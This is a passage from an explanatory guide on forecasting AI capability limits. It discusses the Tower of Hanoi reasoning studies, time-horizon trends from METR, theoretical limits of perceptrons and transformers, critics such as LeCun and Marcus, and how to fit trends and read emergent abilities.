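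Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that models cut long Hanoi answers short because of real or perceived length limits. He reported very high accuracy when he asked several models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, but conceded that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

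His objection to River Crossing was correct, and Apple's revised paper drops the impossible cases. His argument about length is weaker, because by his own estimate 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 or 13 disks, and the models failed well before that. Apple replied that in an eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports tests of up to eight disks in which no answer ran out of space. Asking for a program also changes the task, since a model can write the well-known procedure without carrying out thousands of moves.

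In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the model didn't have to write long answers, but it still had trouble at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Apple had used for three pairs, and it solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The Hanoi failure therefore persisted with a different model and method, but much of the River Crossing failure did not.

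Later work narrows the Hanoi claim further. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a version with shuffled disk labels, which would make a memorised solution useless. Accuracy still collapsed, in a pattern that fits an accumulation of small random errors. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, such errors can make accuracy fall so sharply that it looks like a hard limit, even if the model is equally good at every move. A model with a 99.7 per cent chance of getting each move right would solve seven disks 68 per cent of the time, eight disks 46 per cent, nine disks 22 per cent and ten disks 5 per cent.

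Newer models can go much further without a mistake, at least on a simpler task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The models were given the plan and all the information, so they only had to carry out the steps. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. However, adding numbers is a different task from moving disks, and none of these studies covers the models released later in 2026. The evidence supports only the conclusion that in 2025 several leading models, working without tools, could not reliably write out a few hundred moves that each depended on the last. Whether that amounts to an inability to reason depends on the cause of the errors.

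### How often the system must succeed

A report that a model failed every time is weaker evidence of a limitation than it sounds, because a model that solves a puzzle on 11 per cent of its attempts will still fail 25 in a row about one time in 20. The result can also depend on the settings. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks when the Apple researchers turned off the randomness in how it chose its words, but it solved 18.2 per cent of those puzzles with the randomness on. If attempts are independent, ten tries at that rate give an 87 per cent chance of at least one correct solution. Occasional success is nearly as good as consistent success on a puzzle, where software can check each answer instantly, but not on a task that allows only one attempt, such as holding a wedding.

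The same issue arises with time horizons, which forecasters usually quote at a 50 per cent success rate. Sinha and colleagues derive a formula on the same simple assumptions as the 200-step wedding calculation. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is

*H<sub>s</sub>* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

Dividing the 50 per cent horizon by the 80 per cent horizon cancels *p* and leaves ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1. Under these assumptions, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a 3.2-hour horizon at 80 per cent. The table extends this to stricter requirements and shows how long a forecaster would wait for the stricter horizon to reach ten hours. It uses a doubling time of seven months, which Sinha and colleagues cite from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents on software tasks, and one of four months to show the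 effect of a faster trend.

| Required success rate | Horizon now | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | none | none |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 7 months | 11 months |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 15 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 24 months | 43 months |

These are illustrations, not measurements. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a reasoning step made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Real tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty, so a model may fail some short tasks and finish some long ones. This tends to widen the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons.

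One person can say a model does a full day's work while another says it is unreliable on tasks longer than ten minutes, and both can be right. Which description matters depends on how reliable the model needs to be for its intended use. An agent that suggests venues is helpful if half its suggestions are good, but one that pays the deposits needs to be right almost every time.

### A checklist

1. Find out which model the testers used and when. If a stronger one has appeared since, rerun some of the tasks or treat the result as history.
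2. Check whether a better system was available at the time, and whether the authors had a reason to leave it out.
3. Note the tools, memory, number of attempts and spending limit. Compare scores only under the same harness, and prefer one that resembles the intended use.
4. Confirm that every task has a solution and that the scoring accepts all correct answers. Ignore absolute scores on questions that someone selected because a model got them wrong.
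5. Treat a success with the same suspicion. Ask whether the model could have memorised the answer, looked it up or passed with incomplete work, then try it on new tasks.
6. Count successes as well as failures, and decide what success rate the job requires.
7. Write the limitation down with its conditions attached, for example: "In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi with more than about eight disks."

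## Finding out what causes the limitation

A failure that remains after these checks could disappear soon or last for decades, depending on its cause. Five causes account for most limitations, and each lasts only as long as some other condition stays the same.

If a mathematical proof shows that a design cannot do the task, the limitation lasts as long as developers use that design. If a model had too little compute or data, the limitation lasts until budgets grow or training becomes more efficient. If no known method would produce the ability at any affordable scale, it lasts until someone invents one. If a model can do every step of a task but makes too many mistakes to finish it, the limitation lasts until the model makes fewer mistakes or catches more of them. The obstacle may also lie outside the model. For example, an AI wedding planner cannot pay a deposit if the bank doesn't let software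 authorise it, however capable the AI is.

| Cause | Question to ask | What would remove it | How to forecast it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved limit of a design | Does the proof cover the whole system, including its tools and written reasoning? | A different design | Find out whether a suitable design exists and whether anyone can train it |
| Too little compute or data | Do larger models of the same kind do better? | More compute or data, or better use of them | Estimate what the task needs and when developers will have it |
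| Missing method | Does the failure persist as models grow? | A new idea that works at scale | Give a wide range of dates, based on how long similar ideas took |
| Poor reliability | Does the model usually get each single step right? | Fewer errors, or better ways to catch them | Extend the trend in error rates or time horizons |
| Obstacle outside the model | Would a perfect model still fail? | A change in law, hardware or customers' habits | Study legislative timetables, construction times and adoption rates |

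The Tower of Hanoi failures of 2025 show how to tell poor reliability from a missing method. The models failed even when given the procedure, and their failures fit a pattern of small random errors, which points to poor reliability. A model that gets 99.7 per cent of moves right has an even chance of making about 230 moves without an error. Cutting its error rate tenfold would raise that to about 2,300 moves, but since each extra disk doubles the number of moves, the model would gain only three or four disks. A forecaster who counted disks would therefore miss most of the rapid progress that measuring errors per move would show.

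The apparent cause of a limitation can also have a cause of its own. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, mainly because of privacy. An AI therapist would seem to lack data because a confidentiality rule keeps it scarce, and buying more chips won't change that rule.

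### Perceptrons and the XOR proof

Proofs seem to be the strongest basis for a forecast. The best-known example concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. The simplest perceptron has a single layer, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Such a device cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and suppose the perceptron outputs 1 when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* ≥ 0. The university slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* write out what each case requires:

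| Inputs | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | *b* < 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* < 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* ≥ 0. Adding the top and bottom ones gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b* < 0. No values of *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* satisfy both, so no amount of training will help.

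Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, found the same contradiction in pictures. They asked whether a perceptron whose units each receive a small patch of an image could detect if a figure is all in one piece. They drew a broken figure that becomes connected if either its left or right end is altered, but not if both are. Each alteration alone has to push the perceptron's total over the threshold. Both together push it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

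A second layer removes the XOR limit. One unit outputs 1 when *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0.5, meaning at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 when *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0.5, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

Minsky and Papert knew about such machines, and their introduction lists one type, the Gamba perceptron, whose first-stage units are themselves perceptrons. But they doubted that adding layers would be useful, and wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" (quoted in O'Toole, 2026, *Quote Origin*). Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that the neural network approach was dead, when it had shown much less. According to the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, nobody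 in 1969 knew an efficient way to train several layers. Backpropagation, which is such a method, became widely known only in 1986.

People therefore drew a wrong forecast from a correct theorem. But even someone who saw in 1969 that two layers would suffice would have had to guess when researchers would learn to train them, since the proof gave no information about that. It took 17 years. The book may even have lengthened the delay, because funding for neural networks fell after it was published, though according to the course notes the decline had several causes.

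### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, letting each position draw on information from others. The parallel processing makes training fast, but the fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can perform before it produces its next token.

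*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this limit precise. It assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It then proves that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. Under standard conjectures, this rules out many problems in which each step depends on the last, such as working out who sits where after a long list of seat swaps at a table.

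The result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and it doesn't cover models that take their own output as input, as chatbots do with every word they generate. It also depends on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC<sup>0</sup> might still turn out to equal P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as some power of the input's length.

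The exclusion matters most. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. When the model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the top layer re-enters at the bottom, and the sequence of steps can continue. For the seat swaps, the model can write down the seating after each swap, so that it only ever has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length *n*, using a slightly idealised transformer:

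| Intermediate tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little more |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the seat swaps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The limit disappears in theory if the model is allowed to write enough text, but it may remain in practice because, according to the paper, running a large model that many times would probably be too expensive.

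Even without written steps, the limit may affect only inputs larger than any that users care about. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers are enough to track the state of such a machine over 107 symbols, or to decide whether two points are connected in a network of 128 points. With 80 layers, a model could handle 440,000 symbols or 2.1 billion points. Every four extra layers double the sequence length, and every two double the network size. These figures show that suitable weights exist, but training might still fail to find them. In the paper's state-tracking experiments, however, the depth that models needed to learn the task closely matched the theory. Kolaitis and Sengupta still regard the link between such theorems and real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

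*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) is an example of how relying on a limit of this kind can mislead a forecaster. Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027 people will broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau, partly because he thinks a model with 96 layers cannot solve a problem that takes more than 96 steps per token. His example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. A model probably can't do that in one pass unless it has memorised the answer, but it can write the steps down. The number of layers also doesn't set a simple ceiling on the number of steps, since the 2025 results show that some long sequences have parallel shortcuts.

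Lunt calls written reasoning a "hack" and wrongly says each new token wipes the model's working memory. At each step, a transformer can consult its internal states from all earlier positions. He is right that results from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the written token, which is a narrow channel. But no theorem supports his claim that good jokes and scientific ideas need a kind of search that can't fit through that channel, and he himself calls it an intuition. He also expected AI to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027, and Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that AI did this early, at least for simple turn-based games.

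Both cases support the rule that a proof applies only to the design it describes. Some proofs do apply to every design, because no computer could solve certain problems once they are large enough. People can't solve those either, so these proofs give no reason to think AI will fall short of human ability.

### Claims about meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate.

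"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and then starts impersonating one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to build a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

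Armstrong and colleagues recommend deriving testable predictions from even the most philosophical arguments. Bender and Koller made such a prediction in 2020. They asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any model trained only on text would fail too. That same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, also trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

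This failure doesn't refute their main claim, which is compatible with both good and bad performance and is therefore of little use to a forecaster. An octopus that gave excellent advice about bears would still, on their definition, not have learned what the words mean. To conclude that its advice would be poor, they also had to assume that text doesn't contain enough information to produce the right answer. Forecasters can test that assumption empirically, one task at a time. Many later models also train on images and on the results of running code, so they no longer learn from form alone.

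### Grind and insight

When a limitation comes from a missing method, the forecaster has to predict an invention. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind and insight. Grind means applying work and resources to a problem when people are confident that these will be enough. Insight is needed when the solution depends on an idea nobody has had yet. The difference is a matter of degree, and many projects need both.

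People can forecast grind fairly well. Armstrong and colleagues observe that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't working on it themselves. The steady improvement of computer chips was grind on a huge scale, and the efforts of many engineers averaged out to a predictable curve. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to settle since the nineteenth century. Nobody can measure what fraction of a proof they have, so forecasters have no trend to extend.

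A simple model shows how much wider the range of dates should be. Suppose the missing idea has the same chance of arriving each year. If *h* is the rate of arrival, the probability that it has come within *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − e<sup>−*ht*</sup>.

A forecaster whose median is ten years must then allow a 10 per cent chance that the idea arrives within 18 months and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 33 years. Builders rarely give so wide a range for a bridge. If ten years pass without success, the model still gives a median of ten more, and in practice she should also suspect that her estimate of *h* was too high.

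The forecast range narrows when many laboratories are trying different methods, any of which might work. It also narrows once a crude version of a method exists, because improving it is closer to routine work. A forecaster should therefore find out whether a method described as missing doesn't exist at all or exists but works badly.

### Continual learning

The most prominent candidate for a missing method is continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can learn things during a session, but it starts the next session without them unless the harness supplies a record.

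In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that this is the main reason language models have not replaced more office workers. He had spent many hours trying to get them to help produce his podcast. They did passably on small language tasks, but he couldn't teach them to do better. People are valuable, he wrote, largely because they build up context, study their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, where each gets one try and is sent away after the first mistake, and the teacher then writes instructions for the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became.

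Patel still gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any office job. He also expected a sudden jump in AI's value when that happened, since copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes the much stronger claim that developers can't make up for AI's slow learning with more compute. AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league. A professional needs 23 years, even on assumptions extremely generous to AlphaStar, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people come to the game with years of other experience, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The essay also cites the philosopher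 Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the scale-up of reinforcement learning that developers had already done would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a good argument against relying on scaling up the methods of 2025, but it gives little indication of what better methods would need.

The essay concludes from this that the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 is well below one in 1,000. That is far too confident. If a single missing idea were the only obstacle, a one in 1,000 chance over seven years would imply a median wait of nearly 5,000 years. Several independent obstacles could justify a low figure with less extreme assumptions. But the essay says of one of them, learning from video, that "we have no idea when it will be solved", which is inconsistent with being almost certain that it won't be solved within seven years.

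One reply to Patel is that a model may not need to change its weights if it can keep good enough records. He anticipated this and doubted that a written summary could hold the rich, unspoken knowledge that people gain from experience. The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support both views. Astra got a near-perfect score when its earlier reasoning was preserved, which shows that a model with fixed weights can learn a good deal during a task. It scored much lower when it had only its own notes, as Patel would have predicted. But the test only involves learning a game in one sitting, which is still much less than learning a job over a year.

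Developers can also keep training a model after release. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) describes a method that reduces forgetting by having the model act as its own teacher. One copy sees a worked example and produces an answer. Training then adjusts a second copy, which hasn't seen the example, to respond in the same way. Because the answers are in the model's own words, learning from them disturbs its existing abilities less than ordinary training on the examples does. In the paper's experiments, one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. Companies already do something similar with customer feedback. Cursor reported in September 2025 that it was updating its code-completion model several times a day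 based on which suggestions programmers accepted.

These results suggest that continual learning already has several partial solutions and is no longer waiting for a first insight, which favours a date like Patel's over one like the essay's. But none of them shows an agent getting steadily better at one job over months, as a new employee does. A forecaster could measure this directly by giving an agent the same kind of work for a year and comparing its twelfth month with its first. For example, an agent that had planned 50 weddings should be better at spotting an unreliable caterer than one that had planned none. Once researchers publish such comparisons regularly, forecasters will have a trend to extend.

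### Whether language models are the wrong design

Two prominent critics argue that language models lack something more basic than memory. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they learn from the wrong data and by the wrong method. He calculates that a four-year-old has seen about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of visual data, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model in 2024. Most of what the child knows about objects, space and causes is too obvious to be written down. LeCun doesn't think predicting every pixel of a video would work either, since much of the detail, such as how leaves move, is unpredictable. He wants networks that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and use those predictions to plan. He also argues that a model that produces one token at a time will drift further from a correct answer as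 the answer gets longer, because each token carries some risk of error.

His most specific prediction failed. In a January 2022 interview he said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models could answer such questions within about a year. His argument about drift uses the same arithmetic as the 200-step wedding example, and both leave out the mistakes that a model corrects. Sinha and colleagues did find that some models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, which is evidence for his argument.

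In June 2025 Meta, where Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist, released V-JEPA 2, a model based on his alternative to language models. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting abstract summaries of the footage. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. This shows that LeCun's approach can produce something useful and that AI can learn from video to some extent. It doesn't show that language models will fail at the same tasks, especially now that many of them train on images as well as text.

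Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the problem lies in how neural networks generalise. In the 1990s he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. People who see a few such examples guess the rule and can copy a number ending in 1. The network kept putting a 0 at the end. Marcus concluded that networks of this kind learn patterns close to their training examples, whereas people can learn a rule that applies to anything. Because more data covers more cases but doesn't supply the rule, he wants to combine networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules and variables.

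In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Its forecast of what AI systems would be able to do has proved poor, as the rise in FrontierMath scores shows, but its diagnosis has held up better. The Tower of Hanoi results fit that diagnosis, since several models could write a program that followed the rule much further than they could themselves.

A weakness that disappears when a model can run code is a poor reason to expect a late date, because developers can give almost any model a way to do so. Marcus can fairly call a model that writes and runs programs a combination of network and symbols, and his opponents can fairly answer that the network wrote the program, but a forecaster doesn't need to settle who deserves the credit.

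## Extending a measured trend

When a limitation comes from poor reliability or too little compute, AI systems have usually been getting better at the task for some time, and a forecaster can measure how fast. To extend the trend, she has to choose a metric, a window of past data and a curve to fit. Each choice can move her forecast by years, and people who start from the same data often disagree because they chose differently.

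### Choosing a measure

The measure a forecaster extends should track the ability she wants to predict, under test conditions that stay the same, since a new harness can raise a score without any change in the model. The measure also needs room to rise. Some respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey predicted scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. Epoch AI estimates that 1.82 is the highest average anyone could get, so those forecasts had almost no chance of coming true.

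Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, which is one reason forecasters rely on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how they are measured. METR pays skilled people to complete most of its more than one hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

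The tasks are well specified, and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace ten hours of an experienced employee's work.

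### Choosing a window

A long window contains more data, but some of it describes methods that developers no longer use. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on GreaterWrong, the evidence for a speedup at first came from only six models. After METR's update in early 2026, the post put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. At that rate, horizons grow more than tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

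Trends measured over very short windows are unreliable. METR estimated horizons of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025), 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August) and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late November). Measuring from o3 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 159 days, while measuring from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 gives about 101 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and forecasters should choose a window before seeing what date it produces.

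A forecaster should also use the latest version of the whole series. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons, so adding new figures to an old copy would mix two scales.

### Choosing a curve

If a quantity doubles in equal periods, its growth is exponential. With a starting horizon *H*<sub>0</sub> and a doubling time *T*, the horizon after a time *t* is

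*H*(*t*) = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>.

A two-hour horizon that doubles every six months becomes 16 hours after 18 months. To find when the horizon will reach a chosen length *H*, the forecaster rearranges the formula:

*t* = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*/*H*<sub>0</sub>).

The same formula helps with tasks unlike the ones METR tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose an agent's horizon for arranging weddings is a hundredth of its horizon for software. The wedding horizon is then about 6.6 doublings behind (log<sub>2</sub> 100). It would reach today's software horizon in 2.4 years at 131 days per doubling, or in 3.8 years at 207 days. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, which a forecaster should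 check if measurements exist.

Exponential growth can't describe a percentage score for long, because the score stops at 100. Such scores often follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

*S*(*t*) = 100 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>).

Here *S* is the score in per cent, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date at which it reaches 50, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The forecaster can turn the curve into a straight line by converting each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100:

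ln(*S* / (100 − *S*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>).

If a score rises from 20 to 50 per cent in a year, its log-odds rise by 1.39. Adding 1.39 for each further year gives 80 per cent after one year and 94 per cent after two. A straight line through the raw scores also gives 80 per cent after one year, but an impossible 110 per cent after two.

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to time horizons, although they could also level off one day, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. While a horizon is below a tenth of its eventual ceiling, the two curves differ by less than 10 per cent, and METR's measurements are much less precise than that. Growth up to a five-hour horizon would look the same whether it was going to stop at 50 hours or at 5,000. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore needs a reason from outside the measurements, such as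 a limit on money or electricity.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast on Planned Obsolescence shows how much the window used to fit the trend matters. The longest horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. The end of 2026 is 402 days after that model's release in late November 2025. The table applies the exponential formula with a doubling time of 207 days, which is close to the seven-month trend, and with the shorter doubling times METR estimated later in January for models released since 2023 and since 2024.

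| Data used | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.5 | 115 hours |

Cotra started from the long trend, which she said implied a little less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. A rise from five hours to 24 implies a doubling time of 178 days. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, though she expected METR to be unable to measure a horizon that long. She therefore saw only about a one in five chance of exceeding the figure implied by the trend since 2023, and the trend since 2024 implied a figure nearly three times higher.

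Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the point estimates for the two models imply a doubling time of about 59 days. The confidence interval is consistent with anything from 20 days to more than two years.

In March Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked "much too conservative". Besides the 12-hour estimate, she relied on results from individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although those tasks were unusually well specified. Her new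 guess for the horizon at the end of the year was more than 100 hours. To reach that from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have to double at least every three and a half months, so in effect she had moved from the long window to the recent one.

### When the tasks run out

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because METR had few tasks that were too long for the model to complete. To find where a success curve crosses 50 per cent, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the crossing. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent where there is almost no data, so one extra success can move the estimate by many hours. Human times for long tasks are also less certain, because METR more often has to estimate them.

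On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By early September it had added no newer model. It had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it generally attributes such gaps to limited capacity and its choice of priorities. Cotra forecast the longest horizon METR would report by the end of December, so there may be no trustworthy measurement to check the forecast against. People writing forecast questions should check that the test can measure all the values they think likely, including the high ones.

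Longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. But a team can split a software project that would take one person a year into pieces that take a few weeks each. In an extreme case, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size by passing pieces to copies of itself, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom has suggested measuring how long a large team would need, rather than one person. The two times have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer ones.

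Planning a wedding is hard to divide this way because the decisions depend on one another. Agents might therefore complete year-long software projects but still fail to plan a wedding that takes a human planner far fewer hours.

### Scores near zero

Extrapolation also fails at the bottom of a scale. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend by guessing what the best model of a year earlier would have scored. A straight line through the log-odds would reach 50 per cent in about three years if she guessed 0.1 per cent, but in about 24 years if she guessed 0.4 per cent. Few tests are precise enough to distinguish between those two scores. A straight line through the raw scores would take more than a century with either guess.

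In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness. Before that, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, up from an earlier 0.50 per cent, which gave forecasters a usable slope. A forecaster who expected another rise of the same size in log-odds would have predicted 59 per cent. The agreement may be luck, since she would have had only two points, but she would at least have known that a score of 7.8 per cent did not mean success was decades away.

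A forecaster can look for a more sensitive measure when a score is still at its minimum. An agent that never finishes a game may still complete more levels than last year's agent did, and an agent that can't plan a wedding may already be able to arrange the catering. If nothing has improved, she has no trend to extend and needs another method.

### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

Researchers disagree about why scores stay near zero and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and small ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In one of the paper's examples, scores on simple arithmetic were close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, and improved sharply at that size.

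Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most sudden jumps in ability as models grow result from the choice of metric. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct digits, performance improved smoothly with model size.

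The arithmetic of the 200-step wedding shows how this happens. The table applies it to a ten-digit answer.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A test that counts only fully correct answers would show almost no progress while the model's accuracy per digit rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and then very fast progress as it rose from 80 to 95. Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility themselves.

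Later work suggests that the metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under metrics that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell et al. (2024) found that when they trained models specifically on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have. In some cases, they could use this to predict whether the ability would emerge in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much compute.

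The jump still matters to users, since a couple needs the whole wedding to work, but Schaeffer and colleagues' result gives forecasters a better chance of predicting it. A forecaster who tracks the success rate for single steps can calculate roughly when complete successes will become common, if she knows how many steps there are and how often the agent repairs its mistakes.

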